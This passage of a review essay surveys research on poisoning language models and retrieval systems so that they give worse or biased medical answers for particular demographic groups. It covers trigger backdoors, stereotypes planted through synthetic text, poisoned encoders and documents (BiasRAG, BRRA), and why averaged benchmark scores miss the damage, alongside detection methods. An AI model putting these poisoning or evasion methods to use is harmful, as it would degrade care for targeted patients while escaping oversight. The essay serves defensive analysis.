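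In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) used dialect as the cue. They fine-tuned two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on general instructions plus a few prompts in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) paired with racist replies. They then gave each model the same prompts in both AAVE and Standard American English, and used software to score the replies for toxicity.

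| Poisoned examples | Clean examples, approx. | 1B model: AAVE / Standard | 3B model: AAVE / Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.6 / 0.3 | 5.3 / 0.8 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 1.8 / 1.7 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 8.0 / 1.8 | 3.4 / 1.2 |
| 200 | 4,000 | 23.8 / 11.5 | 35.1 / 4.5 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 1.0 / 0.6 | 16.6 / 0.4 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 4.4 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.5 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 66.1 / 7.4 | 2.4 / 1.8 |

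Abbas and colleagues conclude that even a little poison makes replies to AAVE markedly more toxic, and that the larger model is more susceptible. Their results only partly support this. Four of the larger model's six poisoned versions were less toxic towards AAVE than the model was without poison. Two hundred poisoned examples strongly affected the larger model when mixed with 4,000 clean ones, but had almost no effect when mixed with 15,000. The smaller model showed the opposite pattern. The study makes a reasonable case that dialect can serve as a cue, but it does not reliably estimate how much poison an attacker would need.

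The toxicity scores also missed part of the harm. The researchers used GPT-4o to check replies for racial stereotypes, and it found them even in replies from models with low toxicity scores. When the fine-tuning data contained 200 poisoned examples among 4,000 clean ones, it found stereotypes in 72% of the larger model's replies to AAVE. A hospital that screened a chatbot only for offensive language could therefore miss a polite reply that treats the patient as lazy or unintelligent.

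However, the poison weakened the models' general safeguards. The clean models had refused requests designed to draw out racist content, but the poisoned ones answered them with slurs that did not appear in the poisoned data. A routine safety test might catch this attack even if it included no AAVE.

In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) planted biases through text that never mentions the targeted group. Developers increasingly fine-tune models on synthetic text, which is written by other models. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model with weakened safety training to treat a stereotype as fact while writing stories and computer code. They removed every example that referred to the group, even indirectly, and fine-tuned "student" models on the rest.

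They tested the students with questions that can't be answered from the information given, such as which of several people probably committed a crime. The correct answer is always "unknown". The bias score is

$$\text{bias} = \beta \times (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times 100$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly the model's choices lean towards the stereotype and accuracy is the share of questions it answers with "unknown". After training on the stories, the score rose by an average of 25.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 19.5 for Mistral-7B and 16.4 for OLMo-2-7B. The averages cover four stereotypes, about Muslims, poor people, Black people and men. Each one uses the highest score that the model reached during training, so the typical shift was smaller.

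General benchmarks did not reveal the bias, as scores on science questions, mathematics and programming changed by no more than 0.12 percentage points. The bias also often mainly affected the targeted group. In the Llama model trained on the stereotype about Muslims, the score for Muslims rose by 31.7 points, while the average for other religious groups fell by 3.0. The stereotype about men was less contained in the same model, where scores rose by 16.0 points for men and 8.4 for other genders.

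The attack has limits that matter for a hospital. The students trained only on the teacher's text, so the study doesn't show what a small amount of that text would do when mixed into clean data. The effect was much weaker when the teacher and student came from different model families, and text from a Llama teacher slightly reduced the bias in the OLMo student. Code carried the bias less well than stories did, and mathematics carried almost none. Nobody has shown that clinical notes or medical questions would carry it.

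Cho and colleagues could detect some of the biased datasets before training. The tester has to guess the stereotype first, and the method then checks whether a model assigns the text a higher probability when a statement of that stereotype comes before it. The method flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets, including all six for religion but only one of six for gender, and none of the 12 neutral ones.

The researchers also tried to plant the reverse of three stereotypes, for example that poor people are diligent. The share of free-text answers that a judge rated as biased rose by only 2 to 5 percentage points, compared with 26 to 62 points when they planted the stereotypes themselves. An attacker in medicine may likewise find it easier to strengthen a prejudice the model already has than to plant its opposite.

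### Attacks on a topic or a task

Most poisoning research on medical language models does not concern patient groups. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack on models that use clinical notes to predict deaths, but the attack depends on a planted trigger. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* describes an experiment in which training on text containing 0.001% medical misinformation made harmful answers more likely in general.

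The closest comparison is an attack on a medical topic. In *Silent Sabotage During Fine-Tuning*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, worse at questions about fever. They first tried the equivalent of label flipping, replacing the correct answers to 125 fever questions from Chinese medical exams with wrong ones, but accuracy on fever questions stayed at 79.8%. The attack worked only when they added false explanations that supported the wrong answers.

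| Qwen3-4B | Fever questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 79.8% | 82.1% |
| After 1,300 correct examples on other topics | 79.2% | 81.1% |
| After the same examples plus 125 poisoned ones | 71.6% | 78.9% |

Fine-tuning on correct examples also lowered the model's accuracy slightly, so the fair comparison is between the last two rows. The target damage was then 0.076 and the collateral damage 0.022. The test included only 183 fever questions, so the poison caused about 14 more wrong answers. The effect reappeared in a similar experiment on inflammation, but it was much smaller than the damage in the X-ray and income experiments.

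Label flipping failed here, although it succeeded in X-ray classifiers. Xie and colleagues suggest that a bare wrong answer affects only very similar questions, while a false explanation affects the reasoning that many questions share. Bare answers can still plant a bias if there are enough of them. Wang and colleagues trained their models on answers alone, using 1,500 biased examples per bias, twelve times as many.

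The fever attack also depended on the rest of the training data. When the researchers replaced 400 of the correct examples on other topics with correct examples about fever, accuracy on fever questions rose to 75.4%, recovering about half of the loss the poison had caused. Fifty correct fever examples made no difference. The poison did not affect a smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, possibly because it had little medical knowledge to lose.

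Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, show that planted behaviour in a language model can be largely confined to one kind of request. They fine-tuned 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples trained the models to insert a particular name, place, year or animal when they wrote a poem or story. On the poetry task, the models did so in 39% of cases on average, and 11 of the 12 exceeded 70% under the most effective version of the attack. The planted words appeared in only 0.47% of answers to other tasks, and scores on general benchmarks changed by about 1 percentage point on average.

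This supports the idea that a language model can learn a narrow bad habit without a special trigger. But the 0.47% counts only appearances of a planted word, so it would miss other kinds of error and does not measure collateral damage in the medical sense. A model can also separate poems from other tasks more easily than it can separate one group of patients from another. Two questions about chest pain may be identical except for the patient's sex, and the model would have to answer one wrongly and the other correctly. Wang and colleagues' biased models show that this is possible, but their training data included correct answers for other patients to teach the distinction.

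At full strength, both the fever attack and *PoisonForge* also gave the attacker an advantage that would be rare in a hospital, because the poisoned examples were the only training examples on the target topic or task. A hospital's records would normally include many correctly treated women or older patients, and their cases would counteract the poisoned examples. A demographic group is also broader than a topic, so an attacker who wanted to harm women's care in general would have to affect answers about many diseases.

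Defenders may find it easier to locate poisoning that targets a task than poisoning that targets a demographic group. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) searches for the tasks on which a fine-tuned model differs most from the original model, but harm to a group could be spread across all tasks, with only a small change in each.

### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

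The best-known estimate of how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model is 250, from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. For the largest models, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data.

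The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples they needed. This contradicts the common assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data.

A secret trigger phrase, however, never appears in the clean data, so there are no clean examples to counteract the poison, whatever the size of the dataset. If a share $\pi$ of $n$ clean training examples concerns a particular demographic group, the model trains on $\pi n$ correct examples about that group. For a group that makes up 5% of cases, that is 500 examples in a dataset of 10,000 and 50,000 in a dataset of a million. If the poison has to outweigh even a fraction of these examples, the attacker needs more of it as the dataset grows.

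The fever experiments give some support for this. The attack worked with 125 poisoned examples among 1,300 correct ones. When Xie and colleagues doubled the correct examples to 2,600, it had almost no effect until they also doubled the poisoned ones to 250. But 63 poisoned examples among 650 correct ones, nearly the same ratio, also had little effect, so the attack needed both a minimum number and a minimum share of poisoned examples. These results come from one small model and an attack on a topic rather than a group, so the particular numbers may not apply elsewhere.

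Al Mamun and colleagues needed far less poisoned data when they narrowed the target from the Democratic Party in general to its healthcare policy. Poisoning 0.2% of the data then produced refusal rates of 73% and 76% in two models. By analogy, an attack on one group's care for a single disease might need fewer poisoned examples than an attack on all of that group's care.

Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour requires more poisoned data. Giving one group plausible but worse advice across many illnesses is more complicated than producing gibberish. They also did not test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that normally follows pre-training. In one experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

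Planted refusals can partly survive later fine-tuning. Al Mamun and colleagues trained a poisoned model further on 1,000 harmless examples about cricket. After 150 passes, it still refused between 19% and 27% of questions connected with its four targets. None of these studies held the poison fixed while varying the number of correct examples about a demographic group, so we can't tell from them whether 250 is close to the number an attacker would need.

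## The case that the attacks go unnoticed: systems that retrieve documents

A poisoned document in a retrieval system only has to be among the few that the system finds for a particular question, whereas in a fine-tuning dataset, every correct example about the same patients can counteract the poison. Even if correct documents in the store outnumber the poisoned one a million to one, it can still be one of the four or five that the model uses to answer. An attacker can also tamper with the search instead of the documents.

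### Where a fault for one group can enter

Suppose a doctor asks how to treat chest pain in a 70-year-old woman. The encoder turns the question into a vector, and the language model answers from the few documents closest to it. The words "70-year-old woman" influence which documents the system finds. This is often correct, since treatment can depend on age and sex, but it also lets an attacker target a group in two ways. The attacker can add a document with bad advice about older women to the store. That document will tend to score higher when the question mentions an older woman, so the harm falls mainly on that group without any planted trigger. The attacker can also train the encoder to place questions about one group close to documents that are unsuitable for them. The documents may then all be genuine, so checking them for false information would not reveal the attack.

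The damage depends on how often the system retrieves poisoned documents. Let $h$ be the share of the group's questions for which it retrieves one, and $d$ the rise in the error rate on those questions. If the group's other questions are unaffected, the target damage is $T = hd$. If the group accounts for a share $\pi$ of all questions and nobody else is harmed, the overall error rate rises by $\pi h d$. For example, if the group accounts for 10% of all questions, the system retrieves a poisoned document for 5% of the group's questions, and the error rate on those rises by 0.5, then the target damage is 0.025. The overall error rate rises by only 0.0025, or one extra error per 400 questions.

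Tran and colleagues describe a trade-off between controlling the answer to one question and affecting many questions. An attacker who wanted to worsen a group's care in general would therefore need either documents on many illnesses or a poisoned encoder, which can affect all of the group's questions at once.

### Two attacks on demographic groups

Tran and colleagues name two attacks, BiasRAG and BRRA, that aim to make a retrieval system treat demographic groups differently. *Your RAG is Unfair* (Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) introduced BiasRAG and tested it on general text, not medical questions. In BiasRAG, the attacker publishes a poisoned encoder on a public model hub and waits for developers to download it. The attacker later plants documents in a developer's store through a web crawler, a data vendor or an ordinary upload. In their experiments, the researchers poisoned 5%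 of the encoder's training examples.

BiasRAG is a backdoor confined to one chosen group. Its bias is meant to appear only when a question concerns that group and contains a trigger, so the attacker has to get the trigger into other people's questions.

The researchers had the system continue a piece of text in one task and answer questions about social groups in another. They counted an answer as biased if it contained a word from a prepared list, then subtracted a clean system's rate of biased answers from the attacked system's rate. The table gives the results, with accuracy on each task in the last column.

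| Task | Target group, with trigger | Other groups, with trigger | Target group, no trigger | Accuracy, clean / poisoned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a text | 90.1% | 6.9% | 22.0% | 85.4% / 83.2% |
| Answering questions | 75.1% | 12.7% | 15.2% | 78.9% / 71.1% |

The attack worked against several groups. With the trigger present, the rate of stereotyped answers was 85% when the target was Jewish people, 76% for elderly people, 75% for women and 72% for African Americans. When the target was Jewish people, the rates for Sikhs, Muslims and Hindus were all below 10%.

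Bagwe and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their claim that the attack is undetectable under standard fairness evaluations. Even without the trigger, the target group received biased answers in 15% to 22% of cases, which a test of that group could reveal. Accuracy on the question-answering task fell by almost 8 percentage points, and the encoder's top-five accuracy on ordinary searches fell from 90.2% to 82.2%. Elsewhere, the paper reports a loss of usefulness of under 0.6%, which doesn't fit these results. The results come from three runs with a spread of several points, so the exact losses are uncertain. Still, a developer who compared this encoder with a clean one might reject it for poor performance without suspecting sabotage.

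The measure of bias is also crude. The list of stereotype words includes "healthy", "physical" and "simple", which would appear in many harmless medical answers. Subtracting the clean system's rate removes some of this noise, but a word count can't show whether a patient received worse advice.

For detection, the most useful results come from versions of the attack with one half missing.

| Version of BiasRAG | Biased answers about the target group, with trigger | Without trigger |
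|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents only | 59% | 49% |
| Poisoned encoder only | 61% | 54% |
| Both | 90% | 22% |

The trigger made little difference when only one half of the attack was used. The documents-only version more closely resembles group-targeted poisoning because nobody has to alter the questions. It is also much easier to find by testing the group. The comparison doesn't include results for other groups, so it is unclear how well either half confined the harm to one group.

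Attacks that plant documents can also affect groups they don't target. Bagwe and colleagues adapted PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack of this kind, to the same text-continuation task. The adapted attack produced biased output in 14% of cases for the target group and 43% for other groups.

They also tried three defences, which rewrote the question, filtered the data or looked for unnatural text. The rate of biased answers was between 57% and 63% with these defences, compared with 59% without them. The undefended rate in the main experiment was 90%, and the paper does not explain the difference. The documents-only version also had a rate of 59%, so the researchers may have tested the defences on that version alone.

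BRRA, also from 2025, needs less access. According to Tran and colleagues, the attacker works largely without knowledge of the system's internals, adding plausible but biased documents to the store. The attacker then turns the system's biased answers into new documents and adds those too, which leads to more biased answers. A hospital could create a similar loop by accident if it files notes drafted by the model in the store the model searches. Some of the biased documents would then come from the hospital's own staff and software.

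### Poisoned medical images and reports

*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant medical experiment, though the attack does not target a demographic group. The targeted systems search a database for medical images similar to the patient's and pass the accompanying reports to a language model. The attacker can add entries to the database and knows roughly what it contains, but doesn't know what users will ask. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5 and the medical model LLaVA-Med, on two collections of chest X-rays and three of tissue slides.

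Poisoned entries made up less than 1% of each store, yet performance fell by 8.78% on average. GPT-5 lost at most 2 points on yes-or-no questions about one X-ray collection, while GPT-4o lost about 30 points on one set of tissue slides.

The scores below show how an average can hide severe damage. They are for GPT-5 on multiple-choice questions about the MIMIC chest X-rays, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

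| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 75 |
| Clean store | 81 |
| Poisoned store, all questions | 70 or 72, depending on the encoder |
| Poisoned store, only questions that retrieved a poisoned entry | 44 |

If the questions in the last row were no harder than the others, these scores imply that the system retrieved a poisoned entry for roughly a quarter to a third of all questions. The poisoned system also did worse than the same model with no documents, so switching retrieval off could be a crude check for poisoning. The experiment passed only one retrieved entry to the model at a time. In a system that passes several, correct entries might offset the poisoned one.

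If the same damage affected only a group that accounts for a tenth of the questions, GPT-5's overall score would fall by only about 1 point. Yang and colleagues did not try to limit the damage to one group. Chest X-rays reveal a patient's age and sex, so a search by image might favour one group's scans, but this is a guess.

Their result also makes it less likely that staff could find poisoned reports just by reading the stored documents. The altered reports remained clinically plausible. Three simple filters, which checked for odd images, odd text and mismatches between the two, had little effect on the attack's success in the search.

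### How much retrieval varies without an attacker

A hospital that found different documents or answers for different groups would still have to determine whether such differences are normal in an unpoisoned system. Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025), in *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured such differences in one unpoisoned system. They added each of 21 demographic descriptions, covering race, gender, sexual orientation and age, to 100 short texts, making 2,100 pairs of queries. For each query, the system retrieved four comments from about 140,000 online comments that human annotators had labelled as toxic or not. A language model then judged whether the original text was positive, negative or neutral. The added description should not affect that judgement.

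Adding the description changed how many of the four comments were toxic in 599 pairs (28.5%). Race accounted for 47% of these changes and age for 8%, but these shares also depend on how many of the 21 descriptions concerned each trait. The final judgement changed in 18% to 33% of pairs, depending on the model.

Oliveira and colleagues treat these changes as evidence of bias, but they did not add neutral words for comparison. Any extra words can change search results, so part of the 28.5% may have nothing to do with demographics. The figure is also specific to a collection of online comments, and the three models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In medicine, some differences are desirable, because a question about a pregnant woman should retrieve different guidance. Still, the experiment shows that differences in retrieved documents are too common to be a sign of attack on their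 own.

Ordinary design choices can shift bias even more. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, asked seven language models whether they agreed with 1,000 stereotyped statements. They tested each model alone and with documents from Wikipedia or the open web, found either by matching keywords or by comparing vectors. The table shows the range across the four retrieval set-ups for six of the models.

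| Model | Agreement without retrieval | Agreement with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 2.3% | 16.7–57.1% |
| Mistral, 7B | 33.5% | 32.0–39.6% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 5.9% | 15.2–25.0% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 5.9% | 3.3–4.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.8% | 21.0–23.1% |
| GLM-4-Flash | 13.2% | 1.9–5.7% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that retrieval often makes small models less fair and large ones fairer. The effect also varied by group. With web pages found by vector search, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's agreement with stereotypes rose from 9.5% to 47.6% for age but only from 0 to 11.5% for religion. A hospital that saw such a jump for older patients after changing its search software might suspect an attack, although nobody had planted anything.

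*No Free Lunch* (2024) likewise found that retrieval can make a model less fair even when the documents are clean. In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), retrieval reduced the bias of strongly biased models such as Llama and Qwen, but made Gemma and Mistral much less likely to refuse a request. Safety tests on the language model alone may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves once documents are added.

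### Detection compared with fine-tuning

A test of a fine-tuned model remains informative until someone updates the parameters or the patient population changes, but a retrieval system can change every day. As Bagwe and colleagues point out, developers refresh their document stores continuously, and BiasRAG's attacker adds documents only after a developer has probably adopted the encoder. A test before launch covers only the documents in the store that day, so the hospital would have to repeat it as the store changes to catch poisoned documents added later.

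Even repeated tests of the right group can miss poison that affects only some questions about that group. In the earlier example, the poison affected 5% of the group's questions and raised the error rate on those by 50 percentage points. A test with 200 questions about the group would contain about 10 affected questions and produce about 5 extra errors. If the clean system gets 10% of questions wrong, the tester would expect about 20 errors anyway, give or take 4, so 25 would not stand out. To find the fault, the tester would need many questions about the particular illness in that group. A poisoned document about one treatment for one group naturally affects a narrow set of questions, though poison in fine-tuning data can be equally narrow.

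On the other hand, a retrieval system, unlike a fine-tuned model, can log which documents it used for each answer, and staff can read them. They can also change only the patient's group in a question and compare the documents as well as the answers, since the fault may arise in either the search or the answer. Haque, Fu and colleagues note in *Fair RAG* that earlier work on fairness usually studied the two stages separately.

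Once someone notices a bad answer, tracing its source takes far less work in a retrieval system than in a fine-tuned model. Tran and colleagues describe tools that rank the retrieved documents by how likely they are to be responsible, using their position in the search results, their relevance to the question and how much the answer depends on them. An investigator can then remove the suspect document and ask the question again. The equivalent test for a fine-tuned model requires retraining it without the suspect examples.

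Measuring target damage requires a clean system for comparison, which the buyer of a poisoned fine-tuned model doesn't have. A hospital with a retrieval system can make the comparison if it keeps dated copies of its store. It can run the same questions against last month's store and today's, keeping the encoder and the language model fixed. A rise in errors for one group then comes from documents added, changed or deleted since last month, and signed sources and change logs could show who was responsible. This works only if the older copy is clean, and a poor guideline added in good faith could cause the same rise.

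Deleting the poisoned documents repairs the system without retraining if the documents were the only problem. In BiasRAG, the poisoned encoder alone produced biased answers in 61% of triggered cases, presumably by matching questions to stereotyped text already in the store. Comparing dated stores would not reveal this fault if both tests used the same poisoned encoder. The hospital would have to repeat the questions with an encoder from another source, then replace the poisoned one.

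## The case for relying on overall test scores

Developers and hospitals have practical reasons to judge a model by one score averaged over all test cases. The score takes little work to compute once a test set exists, and it lets a buyer compare two vendors, or this year's version with last year's. It also requires no demographic information about the patients, which test sets often lack. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) used six public collections of chest X-rays, only two of which record the patients' race.

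Overall scores also reveal crude attacks, including most availability attacks. Jagielski and colleagues note that earlier availability attacks needed a relatively large part of the training data, such as 10% or 20%. Some attacks on specific groups, such as Chan and Tong's, cause an obvious drop in overall accuracy too.

### How much harm an average can hide

The rise in the overall error rate is an average of the target damage $T$ and the collateral damage $C$, weighted by the shares of test cases inside and outside the targeted group:

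$$\Delta = \pi T + (1-\pi)\,C$$

The formula also works for sensitivity, the share of diseased patients whom the model detects, if $\pi$ is the group's share of diseased patients. This can differ from its share of all patients, since a group that makes up a tenth of a hospital's patients may account for far less than a tenth of its cancers.

Take an invented test on 1,000 diseased patients, 60 of them in the targeted group.

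| Diseased patients found | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted group (of 60) | 54 (90%) | 36 (60%) |
| Everyone else (of 940) | 846 (90%) | 846 (90%) |
| All (of 1,000) | 900 (90%) | 882 (88.2%) |

The group's sensitivity falls by 30 percentage points and the overall figure by 1.8. The luck of which patients end up in the test set could produce a difference of about that size. For a model whose true sensitivity is 90%, the 95% margin of error is

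$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1000}} \approx 0.019$$

or 1.9 points either way. A score of 88.2% is just inside that range. If the tester compares it with a vendor's figure from a different 1,000 patients, both figures carry sampling error and the margin grows to about 2.6 points.

If the group instead made up half of the diseased patients, the same attack would lower the number found from 900 to 750. Overall sensitivity would fall to 75%, a drop about eight times the margin of error. The next table shows how far a group's sensitivity could fall before the overall figure fell by more than 1.9 points, assuming the attack harmed no one else.

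| Group's share of diseased patients | Largest fall hidden by the margin |
|---|---|
| 6% | 32 points |
| 10% | 19 points |
| 20% | 9.5 points |
| 50% | 3.8 points |

Each row amounts to about 19 extra missed diagnoses per 1,000 diseased patients. An overall score therefore puts a rough limit on the total harm, but that harm could still be concentrated in one group, with all 19 missed patients coming from a group of 60.

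A larger test would help. A tester would need about 2,300 diseased patients to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 88.2% from 90%. A developer who still has a clean earlier model can do better by running both models on the same patients. In the example, the poisoned model misses 18 patients whom the clean one found and finds none that the clean one missed, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. In practice, two models trained on similar data each find many patients the other misses, so the comparison would provide weaker evidence of poisoning.

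Better results for other patients can also hide the damage. If a new version of the model detects the disease in 18 more of the other 940 patients, overall sensitivity stays at exactly 90%. A hospital could install an update that raises its overall score while one group's care gets worse.

### Why AUROC can stay level

Label flipping can lower every score in a group without changing the order of its patients, which leaves the group's own AUROC intact. Suppose an attacker changes a random share $r$ of a group's positive labels to negative. If the image reveals the group, a model that learns the altered labels perfectly will give a patient in that group the score

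$$q(x) = (1-r)\,p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the true probability of disease. With half the labels flipped, a patient whose true probability is 80% gets a score of 40%. If the hospital acts on scores above 50%, the model misses that patient. Real networks learn less perfectly than this, but the calculation may help explain why AUROC did not change significantly for young or female patients in the chest X-ray study while missed diagnoses rose.

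The AUROC over all patients does change, because it also compares members of the group with everyone else. Sick members now rank lower against healthy patients outside the group, but sick patients outside it rank higher against healthy members, which offsets part of the loss. These mixed comparisons are also a minority. If the group accounts for a share $\pi$ of both the sick and the healthy, mixed comparisons make up $2\pi(1-\pi)$ of the total, or 11% for a group that is 6% of patients.

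For example, suppose the model's scores for sick and healthy patients follow two equally wide bell curves. The clean model detects 90% of the sick and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy, which gives an AUROC of 0.965. If poisoning lowers every score in a group that makes up 6% of patients, cutting the group's sensitivity to 60%, the overall AUROC falls only to 0.961. If the group makes up half of patients, the overall AUROC falls to 0.946. The group's false alarm rate also drops from 10% to 1%, so overall accuracy may improve if the disease is rare.

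Unpoisoned models show a similar pattern. Lotfinia and colleagues built 117 chest X-ray classifiers and compared racial groups within each of two hospitals. They found no significant difference in AUROC in any model at either hospital, but false positive rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gaps were 12 and 6 extra false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding. The group with the fewest false positives also tended to have the lowest sensitivity, meaning more missed disease.

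### Medical misinformation that benchmarks missed

For language models, the overall score is usually accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of questions with known answers. The main evidence that medical benchmarks can miss poisoning comes from *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025), which concerns medical topics, not demographic groups.

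The researchers trained language models on altered copies of The Pile, a public collection of text that developers often use for training. This simulated an attacker who can put false articles online but cannot access the model. According to the technology site TechSpot, they chose 60 topics, split equally among general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The first models, trained with replacement rates of 0.5% and 1%, produced more misinformation about the attacked topics and more harmful content about unrelated medical subjects.

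The researchers then reduced the amount of poison. In the best-known version, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (words or parts of words) with vaccine misinformation, which is 0.001% of the total, or about 2,000 articles. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes a 4.8% increase in harmful content, as judged by clinicians who read the models' answers. Carew, in a summary for doctors, gives a P value of 0.038, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. This is only just significant by the usual 5% standard, so the evidence for harm at this dose is weaker than the result's fame suggests.

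The poisoned models matched clean ones on all five medical benchmarks. The small number of exam questions about vaccines can explain part of this, but not all of it, since the harm in the earlier versions had spread to other medical subjects. The test format probably matters too. Medical benchmarks are mostly multiple choice, while the clinicians read the models' free-form answers. A model can pick the right option in an exam and still add a dangerous claim to a longer answer.

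Multiple-choice tests are even worse at detecting some kinds of harm to a group. A model that must choose A, B, C or D cannot give vague advice, and a test with few questions about older women gives it few chances to treat them badly. General benchmark scores also barely changed when Cho and colleagues planted stereotypes in language models.

Later reviews state the conclusion more strongly. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that benchmark performance can't serve as a primary safety signal on its own, and the experiment supports this. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* says standard tests can't distinguish models compromised before deployment from clean ones. The experiment used only five benchmarks and one training collection, so it can't show that this holds for every attack. Several attacks on language models,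 such as the one on fever questions, did lower ordinary test scores.

### Checking answers against medical facts

Alber and colleagues also built software that checks each answer as the model produces it. It relies on a knowledge graph, a database that stores medical facts as links between concepts, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The software picks out the medical terms in an answer, looks up the stated relationships between them, and flags any that the graph doesn't support.

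The check caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught (recall, $R$) with the share of flags that were correct (precision, $P$), was 85.7%. Since $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, the precision must have been

$$P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1} = \frac{0.857 \times 0.919}{2 \times 0.919 - 0.857} \approx 0.80$$

For every 100 harmful passages, the check caught about 92, missed 8 and raised about 23 false alarms. If harmful passages were rarer in a hospital than in the study, a larger share of the flags would be false. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the project's senior researcher works, describes the check as fast enough for near-real-time use and compatible with any model. The check is much better than a benchmark at detecting plainly false statements.

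A model can harm one group with advice that is correct for most patients. ACE inhibitors are a standard treatment for high blood pressure, but they can injure a fetus. If a model recommended one to a pregnant woman, a check that looked up only the drug and the disease would find that the drug treats the disease. To catch the error, the check would have to include her pregnancy in the lookup, and the graph would have to list pregnancy as a reason not to use the drug. The same applies to doses and tests that depend on age or sex.

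Withheld or vague advice is even harder to check, because there is no claim to look up. Some biases only change how often a model gives a certain answer. Wang and colleagues trained a model to favour low-intensity medication for Asian patients. That medication was sometimes the right choice, so checking the model's answers one at a time would not reveal the pattern.

Related evidence suggests that automated readers overlook missing information. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models on 500 patient cases, each with a genuine guideline excerpt and a version containing one harmful change. The models chose the altered version in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions. When the change involved a removed warning, deleted allergy information, a contraindicated treatment or a wrong dose, they chose it 54% to 62% of the time, worse than guessing.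 The changes did not target demographic groups. A knowledge graph might do better on wrong doses, but it would have the same difficulty with a missing warning.

### Benchmarks that report results by group

Some recent medical benchmarks publish separate scores for different patient groups, so a drop in one listed group's score isn't diluted by the others. *EarlyDx* (2026), which tests diagnosis of emergency patients from their records, reports F1 scores by race, sex, language and age. The scores were roughly level across race, sex and language but fell steadily with age.

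| Model | Youngest patients | Oldest patients |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark team's own model | 0.802 | 0.718 |
| Nemotron | 0.492 | 0.346 |
| OpenBio | 0.246 | 0.157 |

The researchers recommend reporting benchmark results by age. Such figures would provide a baseline for detecting poisoning. A hospital that found worse results for older patients could check whether other models show a similar decline. But the decline ranges from about 10% to 36% of the youngest group's score, so there is no single normal gap against which to judge a suspicious model.

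Breaking down accuracy by demographic group is of little use if the groups are tiny. *ClinicalBench* (2026) tests how well systems answer questions about hospital records. It reports accuracy by sex, age and race but calls the comparisons "severely underpowered". Its 249 questions about women come from only 26 patients. Systems tend to get questions about the same patient all right or all wrong, so the number of questions overstates how much the test can show.

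It is also useful to divide results by language, although language overlaps only partly with demographic groups. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 28,800 medical items in 15 languages. One measure was how often a model expressed uncertainty when instructed to. The small model Phi-4-mini scored 91% in languages with a moderate amount of online text, such as Bengali, but 25% in those with little, such as Hausa and Somali. An average across all languages would have hidden this failure.

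Other tests change only the patient's group. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) includes 9,346 pairs of emergency cases that differ only in the patient's gender and a name to match. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer to see that a model gives the two patients different priorities. Pairs that also swap the patient's race are planned but not yet part of the test.

Paired questions can also reveal changes that don't show up in overall accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an audit in which adding a demographic description to medical exam questions changed 20.3% of answers across six models. If as many answers became right as became wrong, the overall score would not change. But some of these changes may have innocent causes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applied this method to 150 exam questions, always described the patient as 45 years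 old, though a question might already give a different age. The paper therefore cautions against attributing the results to race or sex alone.

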